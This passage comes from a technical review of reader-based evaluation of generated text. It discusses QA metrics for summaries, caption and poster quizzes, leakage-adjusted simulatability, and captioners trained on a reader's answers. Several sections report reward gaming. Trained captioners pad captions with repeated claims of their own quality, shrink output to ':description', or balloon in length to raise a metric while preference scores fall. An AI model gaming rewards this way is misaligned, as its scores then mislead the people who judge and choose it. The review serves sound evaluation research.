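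To test APES, Eyal and colleagues used news summaries that people had already rated in 2011. Most of these had too few names for the method to work (fewer than one per summary on average), so the test covered only the topic of investigations and trials, with 204 documents. APES correlated at 0.61 with the Pyramid method, in which people check which units of content a summary shares with several human-written ones, and at 0.58 with ratings of overall quality. The best versions of ROUGE, the usual automatic metric, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference, reached 0.60 and 0.54. APES's advantage over them was not statistically significant, and Deutsch and colleagues point out that the test used only eight inputs. A better argument for APES is that it measured something partly different from ROUGE. The two correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7, while the versions of ROUGE correlated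 at 0.8 to 0.9 with one another.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) took the questions from the article instead, so it needed no reference summary. The paper compared its metrics with crowd workers' ratings of summaries by three systems for 100 news articles. The number of questions the reader answered correctly correlated at 0.20 with ratings of relevance, barely better than ROUGE at 0.18. The probability the reader gave to the correct answer correlated more strongly, at 0.31 with relevance and 0.33 with readability. One possible reason is that a clumsy sentence lowers this probability before it makes the answer wrong. Even the better correlation leaves about nine tenths of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

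In 2021, several of the same researchers presented QuestEval, which uses questions generated from both the article and the summary. Questions from the article test whether the summary contains the important information, and questions from the summary test whether the article supports the summary's claims. The questions from the summary address a weakness of every score described so far, which is that a false statement does not lower the score if no question covers it.

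### What the questions miss

Deutsch and colleagues checked how much of a summary QAEval's questions cover before testing how well the metric agrees with people. One of them wrote 801 questions by hand for 20 reference summaries and matched them to the content units that Pyramid annotators had marked. Questions about names alone, as in APES, covered 57% of the units. Asking about all short noun phrases raised coverage to 91% but took about 29 questions per summary instead of 12.

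The remaining gaps are details inside the answers themselves. For example, "a Turkish novelist" may answer a question about who was arrested, but no question covers the novelist's nationality. A summary could get the nationality wrong and lose only part of the credit for one answer, if answers earn partial credit for shared words. The reader and the grader were weaker parts of the system than the questions, however. Deutsch and colleagues annotated 2,900 question-answer pairs by hand and estimated from them that human-level performance at these two steps would bring QAEval close to the Pyramid method, even for single summaries.

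A later paper, *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022), tested whether question-answering metrics can locate the errors in a summary. These metrics ask a question about each phrase of the summary and mark the phrase as false if the article gives a different answer. They located errors less accurately than a check of whether each phrase occurs in the article. One major cause was that a question made from a false sentence tends to contain the falsehood itself. If a summary names the wrong company and the wrong year, a question about the year also mentions the wrong company, so the article has no sensible answer to it. These metrics could therefore be useful for estimating a summary's overall accuracy and still mark the wrong words.

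### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

Agreement with people can mean two different things. Let $m_{ij}$ be the metric's score for the output of system $i$ on input $j$, and $h_{ij}$ the human rating, with $M$ inputs in all. Write $\operatorname{corr}_i$ for a correlation taken across the systems. The system-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all inputs:

$$\bar m_i=\frac{m_{i1}+\dots+m_{iM}}{M},\qquad \bar h_i=\frac{h_{i1}+\dots+h_{iM}}{M},\qquad \rho_{\text{sys}}=\operatorname{corr}_i(\bar m_i,\bar h_i)$$

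The output-level correlation compares the systems' outputs on one input at a time and then averages the results:

$$\rho_{\text{out}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{corr}_i(m_{ij},h_{ij})$$

The system-level correlation is usually higher because averaging over many inputs cancels random errors. Suppose that the systems' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, that people measure it perfectly, and that the metric adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points to every output. On a single input, the correlation between the metric and human scores is about $1/\sqrt{1+9}\approx0.32$. Over 100 inputs, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks to 0.3 points, and the correlation rises to about $1/\sqrt{1+0.09}\approx0.96$. A metric can therefore rank summarizers well even if it is a poor guide to which of two individual summaries is better.

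QAEval shows the same contrast on real data. Deutsch and colleagues tested it on 92 inputs from the 2008 and 2009 evaluations, with more than 50 systems each, and on 100 news articles with 16 systems. At the system level, it beat the other automatic metrics on most comparisons and matched the Pyramid method. For single summaries, it lagged behind existing metrics in some settings.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from one input to the next. If the metric favours long outputs and one system always produces them, that system keeps its advantage no matter how many inputs are averaged.

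System-level agreement is what matters for choosing a summarizer, but output-level agreement is more relevant when the score is used as a reward, because training typically compares several attempts at the same source and reinforces the better ones. Even output-level agreement is an imperfect measure, because those attempts all come from one system and probably differ less in quality than the outputs of 16 different systems, which makes them harder to rank. A published system-level correlation can therefore greatly overstate how well a metric would work as a reward.

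### Captions as substitutes for images

Current versions of the method use a general-purpose language model as the reader and ask many more questions. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a caption can replace its image. The benchmark has 657 images, including photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots, with about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. Experts listed the kinds of information that each use requires, and models then wrote questions for every kind. To remove questions that can be answered without the image, the researchers had a language model attempt each question ten times from the text alone and discarded those it got right noticeably more often than chance.

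The reader, a text-only model called Qwen2.5-72B, gets the caption and the question. Except on yes-or-no questions, it can also choose "cannot answer". A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores $1/K+0.05$, where $K$ is the number of ordinary options, or 0.30 when there are four. Yang and colleagues intend this scoring to favour captions that leave out a detail over captions that mislead.

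The incentive is weak, though, because guessing can still raise the expected score, as with the API guide. If the reader believes the caption, stating an uncertain detail helps on a four-option question whenever the detail has more than a 30% chance of being true.

The benchmark detects losses that ordinary image tests miss. GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, and the reader scored about 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored about 1 point apart when answering from images, but the reader's scores with their captions were 17 points apart.

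CaptionQA has no penalty for length. Yang and colleagues asked models for captions of different lengths and compared the scores. Going from 21 words to 317 raised the average score by about 34 points, but going from 317 to 471 added less than half a point. When the prompt listed the kinds of information to cover, the captions were even longer but scored about 11 points lower than those from the request for a very long description, partly because the models filled in the list like a form. So when models haven't been trained to do well on the test, extra words soon stop raising the score.

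A random tenth of the images ranks the models almost exactly as the full set does, which shows that the score is consistent with itself but doesn't test whether it matches human preference. The closest evidence on preference comes from *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for several models on both CaptionQA and CapArena, a benchmark in which a model judge compares captions as a substitute for human preference. For the seven off-the-shelf models, the two benchmarks' rankings have a rank correlation of 0.86. Both rankings put LLaVA-1.5-7B last and Google's and OpenAI's newest models in the top three places, but the order within the top three differs.

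Caption scores may not need to match human preference. Yang and colleagues argue that many captions now go straight into search, recommendation or agent software, where a language model reads them. On that view, a caption's quality depends on how well the model does its task with it, and a caption that people find tedious may still be good. The argument applies only to captions that no person will read, and only if the deployed model interprets them much as the test model does.

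### What a quiz reveals about a poster

Conference posters are made for people to read. *Paper2Poster* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a quiz to test how much of a research paper a poster conveys. For each of 100 AI papers, OpenAI's o3 model wrote 50 questions on details and 50 on general understanding of the work. Six models that can read images then took the quiz using only the poster. For each question, they either gave an answer and pointed to the part of the poster that supported it, or replied that the poster did not contain the answer.

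Raw accuracy favours posters crammed with text, so the quiz adjusts for length. If $s_r$ is the raw score, $L$ the length of the poster's text and $W$ the median length of the authors' own posters, the adjusted score is

$$s_a=s_r\left(1+\frac{1}{\max(1,\,L/W)}\right).$$

The metric doubles the raw score of a poster no longer than the median and multiplies the raw score of a poster twice the median length by 1.5. A raw score of 60 at the median length and a raw score of 80 at twice that length both become 120. Shortening a poster below the median length does not increase the multiplier.

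This length adjustment can change the ranking. The authors' posters averaged 59.2 before it, against 58.2 for those from PosterAgent, Pang and colleagues' own system, but PosterAgent led by 116.1 to 111.8 after it. Pang and colleagues nevertheless write that the authors' posters are the best after the adjustment, which contradicts their own results table.

One PhD student took the quiz on posters for five papers, and the student's scores followed roughly the same pattern as the models' scores. With only one person and five papers, this is weak evidence that models can replace a human quiz-taker. The comparison does not test whether people think the high-scoring posters are better.

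*From Transient Prompts to Persistent Control* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison possible. The researchers ran the quiz with three reader models. In 1,175 trials, they also had 15 people with research training in AI rank posters from seven sources. The rankers did not know which source had made which poster. A first place earned three points, a second two and a third one. Two of the sources, both called PosterVisor, were the researchers' own systems.

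| Source of the poster | Raw quiz score | Quiz score adjusted for length | Points from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's authors | 71.5 | 134.0 | 1,605 |
| PosterVisor-PPT | 64.5 | 128.9 | 1,499 |
| P2P | 66.1 | 132.1 | 1,151 |
| PosterVisor-HTML | 66.8 | 133.1 | 1,066 |
| PosterGen | 58.5 | 117.0 | 740 |
| PosterAgent | 67.1 | 129.3 | 504 |
| PPTAgent | 41.2 | 82.3 | 371 |

The raw score has a rank correlation of 0.50 with human judgement and the adjusted score 0.68, so correcting for length seems to help. But most of the agreement comes from the two ends of the table, where every ranking puts the authors' posters first and PPTAgent's last. Among the five sources in between, the correlation is −0.4 for the raw score and 0.1 for the adjusted one, and with so few sources neither differs reliably from zero. The quiz is useful for separating good posters from broken ones, but it gives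 little help in choosing between two reasonable systems.

PosterAgent has the highest raw quiz score of the automatic systems but ranks next to last in human judgements. In an earlier study, *PosterGen* (2025), 30 researchers also rated PosterAgent's posters below PosterGen's for layout, colour, typography and technical quality, although PosterGen scores almost nine points lower on the raw quiz.

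People may rank a poster by its looks while the quiz measures what a reader can learn from it, so these results do not prove the quiz wrong. *PosterHarness* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which a model judge preferred the look of its posters but denser ones kept slightly more of the facts. It proposes asking the same people which poster they prefer and testing what questions they can answer from the posters. That would show whether people also learn more from an attractive poster, which neither a preference ranking nor a quiz taken by models can show.

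### Agreement before and after optimization

Even a high correlation between quiz scores and human ratings on existing outputs would not rule out extremal Goodhart. Among systems not tuned to the quiz, more capable ones tend to write more clearly, choose better facts and make fewer mistakes, which raises both their quiz scores and their human ratings. A system trained on the quiz can raise its quiz score without those improvements.

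This can happen without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues removed four components from PosterVisor-PPT, one at a time. Each removal raised the quiz score, in one case only slightly, and lowered the rating from a model judge. The largest quiz gain, from 64.5 to 67.3, came from removing a check that stops small repairs from hiding structural faults in the layout. That removal also lowered the judge's rating from 3.82 to 3.50 out of 5, the lowest of the five versions. A developer who chose by quiz score alone would ship that version.

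The caption benchmarks diverge more sharply under training. Ye and colleagues found that CapRL, the captioner trained on a reader's answers, scored 12.6 points higher than the model it started from on CaptionQA but 16.6 points lower on CapArena, and its captions became three times as long.

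## Control experiments that test whether the reader needed the artifact

Even a score that agrees with human ratings may come from readers who already knew the answers or from artifacts that leaked them. To check for this, researchers run control experiments that remove the artifact or replace it with one that contains only the answer. They have done this most thoroughly for explanations of a model's behaviour.

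### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation can sound sensible and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Under the simulatability standard, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the model will do, regardless of how it sounds. The reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches what the model actually produced, even when the model was wrong.

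*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied this standard to explanations in ordinary language. Its models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reader's success rate alone is a poor measure here, because an explanation that repeats the model's answer lets the reader predict that answer every time.

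Their remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses a small language model as the reader and tests it on each case three times: with the input and the explanation, with the input alone, and with the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the case counts as leaking. Write $s_i(x,e)$ for the reader's success on case $i$ with both input and explanation, $s_i(x)$ for its success with the input alone, and $k_i$ for leakage, which is 1 if the case leaks and 0 if not. With $n_k$ cases in group $k$,

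$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(s_i(x,e)-s_i(x)\big),\qquad \text{LAS}=\frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

Each group's gain is an ordinary uplift. Leaking cases are usually far more common, so the groups get equal weight to keep those cases from dominating the score. Human explanations leaked in about 85% of cases in CoS-E, the everyday-question collection, and about 97% in e-SNLI, the sentence-pair collection. Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good explanation often includes its conclusion.

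These rates are estimates. A reader that guesses among three options is right a third of the time, and LAS counts each lucky guess as a leak. But when the researchers took the reader's place for 600 cases, they found 87 leaks that the model had missed, compared with 45 cases where only the model flagged a leak.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. From the inputs alone, the reader correctly predicts 54 of those 90 outputs and 6 of the other 10. With the explanations, it correctly predicts all 90 but only 5 of the other 10. The ordinary uplift is 35 points, from 60% to 95%. The gain is 40 points in the leaking group and −10 in the other, and LAS is the unweighted average of the two, 15 points.

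The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the everyday questions, the reader predicted 92.3% of one model's outputs when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of the human answers when given human explanations. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's explanations scored −1.3.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations. The ratings were only weakly related to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. Human ratings can therefore favour the leakage that a control experiment is meant to detect, and a downstream score inflated by leakage could agree with them for that reason.

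### Leakage that survives the adjustment

The leaking group still contributes half of the score. In the example, its gain would be 40 points even if its explanations only repeated the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) adds that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because one group is empty. LAS can also be high when all but one leak. If 99 explanations only repeat the answer, for a gain of 40 points, the remaining one determines the other half of the score. LAS is 70 points if that explanation corrects the reader's prediction, 20 if it changes nothing and −30 if it misleads the reader.

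*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the objection by comparing human explanations with versions that only gave the answer or restated the question and answer as a sentence. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation notes that Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. The table gives LAS as a fraction, so 0.10 is 10 points.

| Explanation | Yes-or-no questions | Multiple-choice questions |
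|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 0.024 | 0.365 |
| Human explanation plus the answer | undefined | 0.373 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | 0.425 |
| Answer only | undefined | 0.506 |

On both kinds of question, LAS ranked an empty restatement above the human explanation, and on the multiple-choice questions it ranked the bare answer first. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem with machine-written explanations. A generator that saw only the label got a LAS of 0.068, while the same kind of generator with all the material it was supposed to explain got 0.047.

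An alternative is to count only what an explanation adds to a restatement of the question and its answer. *REV* (2022) uses such a restatement, which it calls a "vacuous" explanation, as its baseline. Jiang and colleagues point out that the restatement may already determine the answer, leaving a real explanation almost nothing to add. On the yes-or-no questions, REV scored human explanations at −0.038 and the bare answer at 0.147.

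For their own metric, Jiang and colleagues identify the words that give the answer away, create edited copies in which those words point to other answers, and train the reader to ignore them. On the yes-or-no questions, human explanations scored about 0.12, with or without the answer attached, and both empty versions scored about 0.04. The metric does not check whether an explanation is true, so a false one that looks informative could still score well.

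### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues proposed a different test, in which the reader is a student model that learns to imitate a teacher model. One copy of the student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs, and a second copy also gets the teacher's explanations. Both copies then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations, so no explanation can leak the answer during the test. The explanations are scored by how much more accurately the second copy predicts than the first.

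The researchers' main teacher was a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. To check for gaming, they added a trivial method that highlighted the first tenth of the words in reviews the teacher had labelled positive and the next tenth in those it had labelled negative. A student given these highlights at test time could work out every answer from their position, but during training they add no information because the student already has the teacher's outputs.

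With 1,000 training reviews and no explanations, one student matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. Agreement rose to 93.9% with the best real method, which highlighted the words with the largest attention weights, but fell to 82.8% with the trivial highlights. In one other set-up, the trivial highlights appeared to raise agreement by six points, but random highlights raised it by almost five, so the student probably gained from the extra training exercise rather than from the code.

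An "explanation" that listed all the teacher's internal parameters would pass this test, because a student could use it to copy the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues close this loophole by allowing only formats that people can understand and by using several kinds of student. Removing the artifact makes more sense for an explanation, which is supposed to teach a pattern that carries over to new cases, than for a manual, which programmers normally keep open while working.

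It is uncertain whether the results apply to people. Pruthi and colleagues had 30 crowd workers study 40 reviews with highlights and then predict the classifier's output on 20 reviews without them. Workers who had seen attention highlights were right 69% of the time and those who had seen random highlights 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten people per group is too few to show that the highlights are useless, but the study does not support the automated ranking. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) attributes the mismatch to the automated test, which was not designed to reproduce what people in such a study see.

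The choice of test can also change the result. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) scored the same explanations with a student of this kind and with a model that could read the explanation during the test. For explanations that fill a fixed template with the most influential words, the gains on the two tests were weakly or even negatively correlated.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

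Even after leakage is removed, the reader may never have needed help. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) developed an automated simulatability test for concept explanations, which describe a classifier's workings as a list of concepts. For a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, a concept might appear as a group of words about dentistry, with a note that the concept counts strongly towards "dentist".

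In the fullest version of the test, the reader gets a description of the task, the explanations, and 20 example texts with the classifier's outputs. It then predicts the outputs on 20 new texts, which come without explanations because those would reveal the outputs. Three reader models ranked the methods for extracting concepts similarly. But when the class names were visible, the main reader, GPT-4o-mini, did about as well without explanations as with them, and Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself.

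In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replicated the study and examined this suspicion. They used six datasets covering biographies, film reviews (two sets), news topics and emotions (two sets), with 50 random samples of 40 texts for each choice of classes. The readers were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides concepts, the explanations included highlighted words and short written rationales. The resulting ranking of concept methods broadly matched the original.

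The most revealing condition gave the reader only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. The reader still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the texts in each sample, so a reader that always gave the true answer would match it only half the time. To reach 0.7, a reader that matches every correct output must also match 40% of the errors, because $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. The readers had seen none of these errors, so they must have made many of the same mistakes on their own, perhaps by confusing similar occupations in the same way.

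Explanations added little to the readers' scores. Concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three points for Qwen, Gemma and Phi. Highlighted words raised it significantly only for Qwen, and rationales did not reliably raise it for any of the three. These three readers agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. For Llama, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

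The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another showed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as a concept that counts against "dentist". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712.

The problem was clearest on IMDB, one of the film-review datasets. Without explanations, every reader gave the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time, because they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicitly telling Qwen to reproduce that output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most on the harder of the two emotion datasets, where the readers had to separate similar labels such as anger and annoyance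 and did worse on their own.

### Hiding the class names

To keep readers from solving the task themselves, the original ConSim study replaced the class names with codes, so that "Surgeon" became "Class_0". A reader could still recognize a surgeon's biography but did not know which code to give. With the names hidden, explanations clearly improved the scores, which seemed to show that the reader was now using them.

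As a control, Poché and colleagues added a baseline explanation whose only concept for each class is the class's name. When the names were visible, this baseline was useless because it explained "surgeon" with "surgeon", and it scored within 0.002 of having no explanation. When the names were hidden, readers could learn from it that Class_0 meant surgeon, and it beat the best real method by 0.022, even though it contains no information about how the classifier decides.

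In Poché and colleagues' results, the baseline scored 0.138 higher than having no explanation. The best real method scored 0.022 lower than the baseline, so it gained about 0.116. Decoding the class names is enough to produce a gain of that size. The real methods may also have helped in other ways, but we can't tell from the anonymized score. Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a concept made of words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" identifies the class almost as clearly.

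### When a small gain is still a real one

Poché and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that the explanations went unused. The explanations may have added little information that the reader lacked, or the reader may have failed to use helpful information because it was easier to classify the text without it. A positive control, an artifact known to contain the needed information, can help distinguish these cases, and some documentation trials include one. The readers in Poché and colleagues' study were also fairly small models that did not reason before answering, and the tasks were familiar.

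In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits with a design that partly avoids both shortcuts. They asked 18 language models to make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The reader saw the question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Since the reader already had the first answer, an explanation that only repeated it would add nothing.

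Averaged over five readers, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model. The normalized gain was 11% to 36.5%. No explanation could have brought it to 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a normalized gain of 35.6%, while even a reader that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

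To check whether the gain depended on the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so 88% to 95% of it remained. A model's own explanation therefore has a real but small advantage. Most of the benefit came from information another model could supply, possibly because the models judge such cases on similar grounds.

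An average gain can also hide harmful explanations. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

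### Controls for other artifacts

The same controls apply to captions, summaries and manuals. The basic control is a baseline, the reader's score without the artifact, which is subtracted from the score with the artifact to get uplift. Without this baseline, a reader model's score of 0.7 in the replication could have been mistaken for evidence that the explanations worked. A gain near zero is also ambiguous if the baseline is high. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes this problem in its own test, in which people and models make each prediction without the explanation and then with it.

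A leakage-only baseline is an artifact that contains only the answers. For the payment service's API guide, it could be a list of answers to the ten questions. If the reader does as well with the list as with the guide, the questions test only whether the reader can look up an answer. The evaluator then needs tasks that require the reader to apply or combine what the guide explains, such as writing a program that issues a partial refund.

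Evaluators can also choose more cases in which prior knowledge misleads the reader. For the API guide, these would be places where the service departs from common practice. Builders of caption tests similarly discard questions that a model can answer without the image. Pruthi and colleagues' film-review classifier was right 93.5% of the time, so a person asked to predict its output could have scored 93.5% by ignoring it and judging every review correctly. For the study with crowd workers, the researchers raised the share of classifier errors to half, which lowers that person's score to 50%.

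The uplift also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs in the test set. Suppose explanations raise a reader's success on the classifier's errors from 0% to 30% but lower it on the correct outputs from 100% to 97%. On the balanced set, the uplift is 13.5 points. At the classifier's actual error rate of 6.5%, the same explanations lower the reader's overall success by about 0.9 points. The evaluator should report the two groups separately or weight them by how often they occur in use.

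Poché and colleagues recommend using several readers and reporting each one's results, since an average would have hidden Llama's losses. Agreement between readers is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text can share prior knowledge and shortcuts. Some readers should be people if the artifact is for people. When Hase and colleagues compared people with models, people were better at predicting human answers and models were better at predicting model outputs, with an average difference of 12.8 points.

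## Experiments that train captioners and summarizers on a reader's answers

A downstream score can agree with human ratings and pass every control experiment, but still fail once a writer is trained on it. Image captioning is the best-documented case, because several research groups have trained captioners from the same starting model and measured one another's results. Training on such a score began earlier, in summarization.

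### Early rewards for summaries

Kristjan Arumae and Fei Liu, in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), trained a system that summarizes a news article by selecting stretches of its text. They turned the human-written summary into fill-in-the-blank questions, and the system earned reward when a reading model could fill the blanks from the selected text. It also earned reward for sharing words with the human summary, selecting neighbouring rather than scattered words, and staying close to a target length. Without a limit on length, the system's easiest way to help the reading model answer every question would be to select the whole article. Their *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) again combined the reading model's answers with terms for fluency and length.

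Systems that compose their own sentences need even more help with fluency. In their 2019 paper, Scialom and colleagues used their question-answering metrics as rewards, although those metrics correlated only weakly with ratings of relevance. They combined them with ROUGE, which measures the words a summary shares with a reference summary, while continuing to train the model to imitate human summaries. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020), by Luyang Huang, Lingfei Wu and Lu Wang, also used ROUGE to supplement a reward based on the reader's accuracy on multiple-choice blanks. None of these systems relied on the reader's answers alone to keep the text short and readable.

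### How CapRL computes its reward

CapRL, which Xing and colleagues released in September 2025, dropped the extra terms. It rewards the captioner only for the reader's accuracy, apart from the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that can read images, writes five multiple-choice questions about each picture.
2. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attempts each question several times with the picture and several times without it. A question stays in the pool only if the model tends to get it right with the picture and wrong without it.
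3. The writer, which starts out as another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, produces several captions of the picture without seeing the questions.
4. The reader, a text-only model called Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gets a caption and a question, with the answer options in random order, and picks one.
5. A fixed rule checks the pick against the right answer. The reader does this for several draws from the picture's questions, and its share of right answers is the caption's reward.

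If $c$ is the caption, $q_k$ the question in draw $k$, $y_k$ its right answer and $R$ the reader's pick, the reward over $N$ draws is

$$r(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[R(c,\text{shuffle}(q_k))=y_k\big].$$

The filter in step 2 controls for questions that can be answered without the picture. With $F$ for the filter model and $I$ for the picture, it keeps a question $q$ when $F(q,I)=y$ and $F(q)\neq y$. About 75,000 images had at least one question that passed. To test the filter, Xing and colleagues trained one captioner on 20,000 examples it had kept and another on 20,000 it had rejected. The one trained on rejected examples scored 1.1 points lower on average. They attribute the small gap to the filter's strictness, since many rejected questions leaked very little about their answers.

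Suppose four captions of the same picture lead to 6, 4, 4 and 2 right answers in eight attempts each. Their rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.5. Training then makes the first caption more likely and the last less likely, and does not change the other two. One extra detail that answers one more question is enough to put a caption ahead.

One question per picture produces most of the improvement. With 20,000 pictures, one question each raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions each raised it to 48.5. This is probably because the captioner cannot see the question. Any visible detail might be the one asked about, so the best policy is to describe everything, and the captioner can learn that nearly as well from one question per picture as from three.

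### Gains in the first tests

Xing and colleagues compared this reward with ratings from two judge models that scored each caption directly. UnifiedReward had been trained mostly on short captions, and a captioner trained on its ratings wrote shorter and shorter captions until it produced only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B rated long answers higher, and a captioner trained on its ratings padded its captions with irrelevant text, including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) saw the same self-praise when they trained small captioners on ratings from a judge that compared each caption with a reference. In one setting, the trained model's captions won only 7.8% of comparisons with the untrained model's.

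To compare the rewards, Xing and colleagues used Prism, an evaluation in which a text-only model answers questions from public benchmarks using only the caption. With the starting model's captions, it answered an average of 39.9% of questions correctly across eleven benchmarks. With captions from the models trained on the two judges, it averaged 38.4% and 42.5%. With captions from CapRL-3B, which was trained on the reader's answers, it averaged 48.3%, level with the result for the 72-billion-parameter model that had written CapRL-3B's training questions.

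Prism closely resembles the training reward, though. Its questions are new, but its reader is a fine-tuned version of the model that answered questions during training, so a captioner that had adapted to this reader would keep its advantage. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reports smaller gains from its own run of Prism. CapRL-3B led its starting model by 4 points on infographics and 4 on charts, compared with 25 and 15 in the original test. The starting model did better in the new run and CapRL-3B did worse, so the size of the improvement seems to depend on the reader or on how the evaluators prompted the models.

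Pretraining gives a more independent test. Xing and colleagues had CapRL-3B caption millions of images, pretrained new image-reading models on the results, and tested those models on twelve benchmarks with the actual images as input. One set of models averaged 55.5 without this pretraining, 57.1 after a million examples from DenseFusion, an existing caption collection, and 59.7 after a million from CapRL-3B. Replacing only the captions in DenseFusion and keeping its images still raised the average from 57.1 to 59.9, so better images do not explain the difference. The captions therefore contain information that is useful to models trained for a different task, which a trick that worked only on the training reader would not have produced. Pretraining also tolerates flaws that would bother a human reader, because nobody has to read the captions.

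### A rival group measures the same captioner

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues at Apple tested the published CapRL-3B on benchmarks that define a good caption in different ways. They used CaptionQA's questions, CapArena's model judge, and DCScore, which checks a caption's individual claims for correctness and completeness against a human reference. The table also includes two versions of their own captioner, BalCapRL, which starts from the same model.

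| Captioner | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL with equally weighted rewards | 75.0 | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| BalCapRL without the language reward | 76.3 | 53.4 | −51.0 | 375 |

The CaptionQA result supports CapRL. CaptionQA uses new questions and a reader with 72 billion parameters, a text model, instead of the three-billion-parameter reader used in training, so the captions are useful to more than that small reader. However, both readers belong to the Qwen family.

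Ye and colleagues were proposing a replacement, so they had an interest in finding faults, but some of their results favor CapRL-3B. It beats their own captioner on CaptionQA by more than seven points. They also devised a balanced score, the harmonic mean of correctness, coverage and language quality, on which CapRL-3B improves slightly on its starting model, from 46.2 to 47.4.

The fall in preference is less certain than the improvement in the reader's answers. Tang and colleagues ran CapArena with a different judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, and got the opposite result, with CapRL-3B scoring 17.6 and its starting model −6.9. One judge may rate long captions higher than the other does. Neither group asked people which captions they preferred, so it is unclear whether training on a reader's answers makes people like the captions more or less.

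### What happens without a reward for language

BalCapRL trains a captioner on three rewards, which a judge model computes after splitting the caption into single claims. The precision reward is the share of claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the picture. The recall reward is the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covers. The language reward rates clarity, fluency and coherence, but is zero unless the caption is between half and twice the length of the reference.

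When Ye and colleagues removed the language reward, the scores on CaptionQA and DCScore rose by a little over a point each, but the CapArena score fell by 39 points and the captions became almost twice as long. The result looks much like CapRL-3B, although no reader answered questions during this training. The pattern therefore does not seem limited to question answering and may appear whenever training rewards content but not how the text reads.

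However, removing the language reward also removed the limit on length, because the length condition works only through that reward. Ye and colleagues varied the limit separately, keeping the minimum at half the reference length.

| Longest caption allowed | Average length | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 121 | 74.0 | 46.1 | −17.7 |
| 2 times | 203 | 75.3 | 52.0 | −19.0 |
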